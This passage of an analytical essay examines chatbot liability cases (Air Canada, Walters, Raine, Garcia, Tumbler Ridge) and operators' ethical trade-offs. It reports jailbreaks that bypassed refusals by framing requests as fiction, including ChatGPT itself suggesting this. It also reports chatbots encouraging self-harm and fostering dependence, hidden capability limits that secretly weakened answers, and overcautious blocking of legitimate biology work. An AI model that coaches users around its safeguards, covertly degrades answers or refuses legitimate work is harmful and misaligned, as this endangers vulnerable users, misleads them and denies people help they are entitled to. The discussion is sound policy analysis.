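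The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that he had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another. The tribunal's view is realistic, since most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on a source link.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation by Air Canada. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, breaks this down into five findings: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, the airline made the statement negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and his reliance caused a loss. He received C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*).

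Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian lawyer, calls the ruling against Air Canada a milestone, but an incremental one because the law already held companies responsible for their automated tools. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes it as a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. It doesn't bind other courts, and the facts were unusually favourable to Moffatt. The chatbot was describing its own company's policy to a customer who was about to pay, and the loss was easy to calculate. A traveller who got the same wrong answer from a general chatbot would find it harder to show that its operator owed him a duty to know Air Canada's rules.

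The ruling applies most directly to businesses that put a supplier's chatbot on their own websites. A person who received a wrong answer can claim against the business without knowing who built the chatbot. Depending on its contract with the supplier, the business may be able to recover any compensation it pays.

Suits over medical advice involve much larger losses but harder questions of causation. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He will have to show that he would have seen a doctor sooner without the advice and that earlier treatment would have helped. OpenAI may also ask whether he described his symptoms fully.

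### False statements about other people

A chatbot that invents a crime or scandal can also harm someone who has never used it. In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be wrong and he soon found that the accusation was false. The court also found no evidence of negligence, and Walters had conceded that he suffered no actual loss.

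A defamatory answer often causes harm only when someone overrelies on it. Walters lost partly because the journalist did not overrely on the output. An applicant who lost a job because an employer believed a false accusation would have a much stronger case.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025, alleging that an AI summary in search results had falsely described it as the target of a state lawsuit and that customers had cancelled contracts as a result. The activist Robby Starbuck settled a defamation suit against Meta in August 2025 and sued Google that October. By late 2025, no American court had awarded damages for a defamatory statement by a chatbot, so operators still had little guidance on how much care the law requires.

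### How far disclaimers and terms of use help

A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes may help an operator in court, as it did in the Walters case, because it makes reliance seem less reasonable and a false statement seem less like an assertion of fact. But the standard ChatGPT warning made no detectable difference in the experiment by Kıyak and colleagues, so a court that gives such a warning much weight may be rewarding a measure that did little to prevent the harm.

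A disclaimer is weaker if the company has encouraged people to rely on the answers. Air Canada provided its chatbot to answer customers' questions, so it could not reasonably expect them to assume the answers were wrong. A company has a similar problem if it advertises its assistant as trustworthy but says in its terms that users should not rely on it.

Terms of use are a contract, so they generally bind only people who accepted them. They don't bind a radio host whom a chatbot has defamed or a stranger whose savings a jailbreaker has stolen. In many places, minors can cancel contracts. Some laws also limit the liability a contract can exclude. In the UK, for example, a business can't exclude liability to a consumer for death or injury caused by its negligence.

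A platform's terms of service can determine where a user brings a claim. In 2024 a federal court in Maryland sent Jeffery Battle's defamation claim against Microsoft to private arbitration. Battle alleged that Microsoft's search engine had confused him with a convicted criminal who had a similar name. Arbitration can be cheaper for both sides, but other people harmed by the same fault may never learn about it.

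### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and gave him harmful information. They say OpenAI designed the chatbot to foster emotional dependence and rushed GPT-4o to market. They also allege that the company had technology that could have stopped the conversations, and used it to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, adds that OpenAI loosened its rules for conversations about suicide before Adam died.

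According to the complaint, Adam got past some refusals by saying his questions were for a story, an idea ChatGPT had given him. The case therefore involves both a user's dependence on a chatbot and a failure of its safeguards. No court has decided whether the family's allegations are true.

OpenAI responded on 25 November 2025, attributing the harm, at least in part, to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (Booth, *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*, 2025). Its terms prohibited users from asking for advice about self-harm and from bypassing its protective measures, and told them not to rely on output as their only source of factual information. OpenAI also disputed causation, saying that Adam had reported suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had directed him more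 than 100 times to seek help (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called this response disturbing. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that he complained OpenAI had not addressed the claims about GPT-4o's hurried release and was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to work.

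Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will find that difficult to show, because distressed teenagers predictably ask chatbots about suicide and presenting a request as fiction is one of the oldest and simplest jailbreaks. On the day the family sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

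The company's causation argument is stronger. If a jury believes that Adam was already at high risk and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to get help, it may doubt that a better chatbot would have saved him. But the family can use the same 100 referrals to argue that the system repeatedly detected the danger and OpenAI still let the conversations continue. OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

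On 3 February 2026, a judge combined Raine with 11 other cases for joint handling, over the Raine family's opposition. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all 12 cases until a judge was appointed to coordinate them. In the petition that led to the order, lawyers for other plaintiffs argued that giving chatbots human-like mannerisms is "foreseeably harmful to vulnerable users".

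By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). At a July hearing, plaintiffs' lawyers had predicted the total would reach 50 or more. Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, expects the litigation to last for years. The central question, whether ChatGPT is a product, remains open.

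### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability normally applies to products but not to services. The families in the California cases can succeed by proving a defect if ChatGPT is a product, but they will have to prove that OpenAI was negligent if it is a service, as the company maintains.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, the judge refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as a failure to verify users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas its characters expressed. She also let claims proceed against Google for its alleged role in developing the service (Campbell, 2025, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI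 chatbot*).

The distinction between design and ideas is workable for age checks but hard to apply to a language model. Sycophancy, for instance, results from how a developer trains a model, but users encounter it only in what the chatbot tells them. Garcia's lawyers would call it a design defect, while a defendant would argue that it is part of the conversation's content.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. The judge said only that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage, and National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes her ruling the same way. Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia, overstates the ruling by describing it as a finding that the output is not protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January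 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

The widow in the Florida State University case is contesting a similar free-speech defence from OpenAI. A court could accept that people have a right to receive information from a chatbot and still hold its operator liable in some cases, because free-speech law already allows claims for defamation and fraud.

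### Section 230 and generated text

American websites have another defence under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law. It prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a customer posts a false review of a restaurant, the restaurant can sue the customer but usually not the review site. A company loses this protection for content it helped create or develop.

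Section 230 does not seem to protect operators from liability for a chatbot's answers, because the operator's own system writes them. During a 2023 Supreme Court case about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would probably not cover generative AI, but his remark was not a ruling. OpenAI's defences in the California cases include Section 230, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and courts have yet to settle whether it applies.

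Operators have a better argument against liability when a chatbot mostly repeats other people's words. An assistant that quotes a defamatory sentence from a newspaper and links to the article is acting much like a search engine. If it combines two articles and invents a conviction that appears in neither, nobody else provided the false information. Many answers fall between these examples, so liability may depend on the technical details of each system.

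Stanford HAI points out that a law meant to encourage websites to moderate content could discourage AI developers from training models to refuse. The more a developer shapes a model's answers, even to make them safer, the weaker its claim that the words came from someone else.

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a service's design rather than its content. This has worked against social media companies. In November 2025, a California judge again rejected the companies' Section 230 defence and sent three cases over harm to young users to trial, according to *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025).

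### Suits by the states

State attorneys general can sue without waiting for an injured user. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation, according to Rinkerman's *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, summarise the complaints. The states allege that OpenAI:

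- presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not
- falsely described it as trustworthy and reliable
- let it give dangerous medical advice, encourage delusions, and assist or fail to discourage suicide and violence
- relied on some safeguards that users could easily circumvent
- used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to build dependence
- collected children's data without proper consent

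OpenAI replied that it built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. All of these claims are still allegations.

The states' main claim is that OpenAI misled consumers, which avoids much of the causation problem in private suits. The Raines have to show that ChatGPT contributed to their son's death. A state bringing a deception claim usually has to show that a company made a misleading statement that mattered to consumers, not that the statement caused a particular injury. The accusation about reliability also ties overreliance to how a product is advertised. An operator can reduce this risk by checking its marketing against its own test results, including unpublished ones.

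### When the company can't pay

A user who wins a claim will recover little if the defendant has no money. Character.AI, which investors once valued at over $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval.

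A company found liable may not have enough money to pay the families it harmed. If 20 families each won $5 million from a company whose assets sold for $32 million, it would owe them $100 million, and lenders with a claim on its assets would normally collect first. Insurance might cover some of the shortfall, and the families might also be able to sue a richer partner, as Garcia did with Google.

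The sale also involves records of intimate conversations, and forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of users' chats. Character.AI says the service will keep running and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. An operator can limit this problem by deleting conversations it no longer needs, although it may have to keep those relevant to a lawsuit.

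### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, defines software, including AI, as a product, which settles part of a question that American courts are still debating. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, so earlier versions of a chatbot remain under the old rules. A substantial modification, which can include a major update, can bring an older product under the new rules.

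A person can claim compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data not used for work. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company doesn't comply, presume that its product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely to exist.

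The directive may help less with wrong answers than its definition of software suggests, because its preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's top court considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, even though a reader who followed it was hurt. An operator could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is also just information. A patient could reply that the software that generated the dose was defective. Courts will have to decide, but the patient's argument is better, since a newspaper only prints advice that a person has written.

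The law is clearer on safeguards. Courts assessing a defect must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, which under the preamble includes some foreseeable misuse, particularly by groups such as children. That would probably cover a distressed teenager who pretends to be writing a story, but is less likely to cover an expert who spends weeks finding a jailbreak. A company can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control, so leaving a known jailbreak unfixed could count against it.

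Contract terms can't exclude liability under the directive, although a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses. A European passenger in Moffatt's position would therefore need a different law to recover his fare, and so would a company seeking compensation after a jailbreaker attacked its systems.

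### Whether liability makes services safer

Liability is usually justified as a way to make companies prevent harm, but the incentive is weaker if they pay for only a fraction of the harm they cause. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent injuries worth $40 million. If only one in ten injured users sues successfully, the safeguard saves the company just $4 million in damages, so lawsuits alone wouldn't justify buying it. Many users never discover that an answer was wrong, and small losses like Moffatt's are seldom worth a lawyer's fee. Punitive damages and bad publicity strengthen the incentive, but not reliably.

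Liability can also be too strict. A chatbot may help thousands of people recognise an illness early, while its operator receives only their subscription fees. If the operator had to pay in full for all the harm caused by wrong answers, it might withdraw a service that did far more good than harm. For this reason, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability as the main basis for claims against AI developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. In a negligence case, a court can consider a service's benefits when it decides whether the company took reasonable care.

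Ramakrishnan's more serious worry is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A report that a model handles suicidal users badly could become evidence in court, especially if the company released the model anyway. Claims for failure to warn also depend on what the company knew or could have known. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against testing for such problems at all, although society depends heavily on developers to discover them. He concludes that liability alone is inadequate and, in some respects, perverse.

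However, litigation clearly didn't stop OpenAI from investigating or disclosing risks to its users. The company published a list of planned improvements on the day the Raines sued and introduced parental controls the following month. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests of long conversations. Despite the lawsuits, the company also published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. It may have planned some of this before the suits, and outsiders can't see what it chose not to test or publish.

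Courts can also give companies less reason to stay ignorant of their models' dangers. Failing to look for an obvious danger can itself be negligent. Ramakrishnan proposes that a claimant should be able to take a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely resembling a crime or clearly fails to meet legitimate safety expectations. Claimants would then depend less on the company's internal reports, and the company would gain less by not writing them.

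Even with these changes, developers would have an incentive not to look for subtle or unfamiliar risks, so Ramakrishnan also wants the law to require testing before harm occurs, supervised by government bodies or neutral experts. This is the most convincing part of his argument, because a developer that has to run a test can't protect itself by skipping it. Liability is still needed because regulators will miss some dangers, and because a fine paid to a government doesn't compensate an injured user. The most damaging record for an operator is likely to be one showing that it found a serious flaw and didn't fix it, so it should give someone the authority and budget to fix the flaws found in testing.

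## Ethical choices the operator has to make

An operator has to judge questions such as how many biologists it may fairly turn away to stop one attacker. It can measure how many harmless requests its classifier blocks, and a court may later decide whether it was negligent, but neither would answer that question. The operator should write down its reasons so that other people can challenge them and staff can tell when the facts have changed.

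### Protection or autonomy

Adults don't normally have to justify their questions. Refusing to answer is easiest to defend when the answer could help kill people who never agreed to the risk. Anthropic reasoned this way when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. It says the model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Frustrating some students for a few weeks seems a minor harm compared with helping one of those programmes.

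But the people the safeguards hindered had done nothing wrong and had no say in the decision. Until August, patients who asked Fable 5 to explain a lab result were likely to get a weaker model's answer, and biologists developing drugs still get one. Hugging Face's staff could not get leading models to help them investigate an attack on the company. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, called Fable 5's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026).

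Operators are likely to underestimate the harm caused by blocking legitimate requests. A jailbreak that helps a criminal may make the news, but a medicine delayed by a year because a model refused to answer toxicology questions probably won't. Operators can partly correct for this by asking blocked users what they were trying to do.

OpenAI announced broader limits on 30 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons and how the attackers got them, even if other websites have the information. The limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking, so they will also affect historians and people who plan security for schools.

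Anyone can invent a reason for a request, so an operator has grounds to ignore the reasons people give, even if that seems harsh. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to a Mother Jones article summarised in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), ChatGPT had advised her to get round its safeguards by describing mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. A stronger objection to OpenAI's limits is that an attacker can find the same details elsewhere in minutes. The limits are therefore worthwhile only if they do something else, such as keeping a chatbot from feeding someone's fixation on violence.

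When the main risk is to the user, an operator should usually slow or redirect the person instead of refusing. Suppose a man asks how to fast for ten days. Before answering, the service can explain the dangers, ask whether he takes insulin and suggest that he see a doctor. If it refuses, he may follow a forum post that mentions none of this. The case for refusing is stronger if he shows signs of an eating disorder or another crisis, because he may not want the same thing next week.

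For each restriction, the operator should record whom it protects, which harmless users lose help, and where those users can go instead. The operator should also name the evidence that would lead it to relax the restriction. Otherwise, a temporary restriction may become permanent because nobody is responsible for removing it.

### Safety or privacy

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and an operator that reads those conversations may discover that a user is planning a murder. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when users seemed to be planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team of reviewers, who could ban the account and refer imminent threats to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai reported in Futurism that many people were furious the company was scanning chats at all.

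OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company reviews conversations. Software looks for signs of danger, and trained staff with limited access to user data read the flagged conversations in context. The company investigates serious cases further and notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal against bans.

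OpenAI applied this policy before the Tumbler Ridge attack. Its software flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, and staff reviewed and banned it but did not tell the police because they saw no credible and imminent planning. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack, when her name became public. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible because a user might not mention the target, means and timing of an attack. She wrote that the company would have referred the first account to the police under the new criteria.

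Sam Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). British Columbia's government has also sued.

The argument for reporting the user to the police is that OpenAI considered her account dangerous enough to ban. A ban stops the operator from helping with an attack through that account, but it doesn't make the user less dangerous, and the operator may no longer see what she does next. The police could have spoken to her family or checked whether she had access to guns. Nobody can know whether this would have prevented the attack eight months later.

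The case for restraint is that everyone now judges the account knowing what its owner did. Outsiders don't know how many owners of similar accounts banned by OpenAI never hurt anyone, and most flags for rare dangers are false. According to the website Seek Your Sounds, OpenAI has said that it avoids over-reporting because a police visit can be distressing. If people expect such visits, some people with violent thoughts will stop mentioning them to the chatbot, and it will have no chance to calm these people or direct them to help.

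OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. It also published no outcomes. The policy is working well if 150 of the referrals led the police to a real danger, but if only five did, it exposed about 195 people to police attention for nothing. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and the outcomes would be the most useful figures it could include.

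Once an operator stores conversations, other people can demand them. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 in the previous six months, 62 of which led the company to disclose data. Part of the increase may reflect growth in the number of users.

Courts can make conversations public too. On 3 December 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chat logs, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but the judge noted that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest. She also found OpenAI had not shown that the US law against disclosing electronic communications applies to ChatGPT. An operator therefore can't honestly promise its users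 the confidentiality they would expect from a doctor.

OpenAI also had its own interest in secrecy. It refused to give British Columbia's government the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026), and it is challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Both positions may have good legal grounds, but an operator's appeal to privacy is less convincing when the records could also show whether its own staff made a mistake.

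Some measures protect people without involving the police. In OpenAI's internal tests, giving ChatGPT short summaries of warning signs from earlier chats increased safe responses by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. This is still monitoring, but the model can use the summary without an employee reading the conversation. Another option, especially for self-harm, is to alert a contact the user chose in advance.

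On balance, an operator should report a credible threat to other people even if the user has named no date or target. It should tell users about this policy in plain language before they start confiding in the chatbot. In every serious case, reported or not, a second reviewer should check the decision and staff should record the reasons. If the suspicion proves unfounded, staff should delete the file after a fixed period unless the law requires them to keep it.

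### Openness or secrecy about safeguards

Few people object when an operator hides the exact threshold of a classifier. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it went further and hid from users when one of the model's safeguards was affecting their answers. Anthropic disclosed in a paragraph of the 319-page system card that Fable 5 would limit its effectiveness on requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users would see no notice of this, although they did see one when the cybersecurity or biology safeguards sent their requests to a weaker model. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

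*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave its reasons for hiding the limits. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so the developer needs time to make it robust. The developer can target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and wrongly restrict very few people. This is a serious argument, because openness can be worse for some innocent users. When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that more harmless requests might trigger them.

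Goldman reports that researchers were outraged. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would show users when it restricted a request. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of restriction entirely.

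The critics were right about the secrecy. A user who gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may spend weeks building on it, so the operator has caused the overreliance it should be trying to prevent. She also can't appeal against a restriction she doesn't know about. The harm extends well beyond the 0.03%, because anyone who gets a poor answer to a question about AI development has to wonder whether it was intentional. The paragraph in the system card disclosed the practice but didn't help people identify the affected answers.

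Secretly misleading someone who seems to be building a weapon is easier to justify than misleading other users, since a false answer could waste months of his work. But classifiers make mistakes, and a chemist wrongly flagged as a weapon builder could be hurt by deliberately bad advice about a toxin. Refusing to answer avoids that danger and still denies help to a real weapon builder.

An operator can keep its detection methods secret, but it should tell users when it has restricted an answer. If it makes an exception and restricts an answer without telling the user, it should record why a visible refusal would not work, set an end date and have an outside reviewer approve the decision. Outside review is particularly important when a restriction also hinders the operator's competitors, as Anthropic's did.

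### Revenue or independence

Customers are unlikely to cancel a service if they can no longer do a job without it. An operator may therefore profit when its users lose skills, even if nobody planned this. OpenAI says its goal isn't to hold people's attention and that it doesn't judge success by time spent. It could make this claim more credible by publishing the measures it uses to reward its product teams.

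In the best recent experiments, people often did worse without AI after they had used it to get answers. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants GPT-5 for fraction problems, then removed it without warning. Their screening may have kept more weak participants in the AI group, so they repeated the experiment and tested everyone's ability beforehand. The AI group still did worse than the other participants once the AI was removed, but by a smaller margin.

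In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster and scored 17 percentage points lower on a quiz afterwards. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors.

The evidence on whether AI erodes doctors' skills is mixed, and it concerns software that spots growths during a colonoscopy, not chatbots. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study, widely cited as evidence of deskilling, in which doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after they had begun using it routinely. The study compared two periods, so other changes could explain the fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues,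 2026) reports no significant loss of skill in 13 Norwegian doctors, based on 5,013 procedures before, during and after AI use.

| Study | What people did without AI | Never used AI, or before using it | After using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, first experiment | Solved fraction problems | 74% | 57% |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Solved fraction problems | 77% | 71% |
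| Shen and Tamkin | Answered quiz questions on the new library | 67% | 50% |
| Study described by Sánchez | Found precancerous growths | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Found polyps of at least 5 mm | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, less experienced doctors | Found polyps of at least 5 mm | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian results don't rule out a modest loss of skill. For experienced doctors, they are compatible with anything from 24% lower to 12% higher odds of finding a polyp. The less experienced doctors were still learning over those two years, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures after the AI was removed. A smaller Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), found that doctors who had trained with AI later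 did better, but it included only six doctors.

How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%. In Shen and Tamkin's study, programmers who used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking, such as asking for explanations, averaged 65% to 86% on a quiz, while the rest averaged 24% to 39%. Participants in both studies chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints or explanations may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

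*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, which avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the type of help. Students given an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Another group, whose tutor offered hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam. The researchers changed the tutor's instructions and not the model, so any operator could make the same change.

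Fan also describes a study of 211 people in which access to an assistant improved scores on a later test taken without AI, and concludes that nobody has shown that AI erodes skills across the population. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses longer records of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site and links AI-like practice to slower improvement, except among elite competitors. Those records can't establish the cause.

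Losing a skill isn't always bad. Few people regret relying on a calculator, and it would be patronising for a chatbot to give hints to an accountant who just wants a spreadsheet fixed. The loss is more serious when people need the skill to catch the AI's mistakes. A programmer who never learns to find errors will overrely on the assistant more over time, and his customers may suffer as a result.

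An operator can respect both students and other users by giving hints first on student accounts and direct answers on other accounts, and letting people switch. It should also test how well students perform without the service. If a hint-first design teaches better but would lose 3% of subscriptions, whoever rejects it to keep those subscriptions should have to record that reason and sign it.

### Who is responsible for what

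More than one party can be fully to blame for the same harm. A jailbreaker's guilt doesn't excuse an operator that ignored a published jailbreak for a month, just as a burglar's guilt doesn't excuse a guard who left the door open. Whether a court would find the operator negligent is a separate question.

A party's responsibility should depend first on whether it could foresee the harm and prevent it with reasonable effort. If a lawyer files a brief citing a case that a chatbot invented, she bears most of the blame. If someone representing himself does the same, the operator bears more of the responsibility, because it knows the risk better than he does and could link each citation to a court database. If an expert spends weeks finding a new jailbreak, he bears almost all the blame for the result, provided the developer and operator tested their safeguards seriously and fix the weakness quickly.

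The Tumbler Ridge attacker was responsible for the killings. But OpenAI, as both developer and operator, had information about her that the police may not have had, and could have shared it. It therefore had a duty to review the account carefully and to have sensible criteria for reporting it. Whether it met that duty depends largely on what its reviewers saw in June 2025, which should be clearer from the chat logs.

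Profit is a reason to make a company pay for prevention, but it doesn't prove that the company did anything wrong. An operator that earns money from long, intimate conversations can fairly be expected to pay for crisis staff, even if it did not cause its users' distress. A business customer that replaces its advisers with a chatbot should spend some of the saved wages on checking the chatbot's answers.

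Sharing responsibility is dangerous because each party can assume that another will act. Sánchez notes that a doctor working alone is clearly accountable for a diagnosis, whereas AI spreads accountability among developers, the organisations that deploy their systems, and users. If a pharmacy learns that its chatbot gives wrong doses, it has a duty to stop using the chatbot for doses and tell the operator. The operator has to warn its other customers and press the developer for a fix. Their contracts should name the person at each company who must act on such a warning, and how soon.
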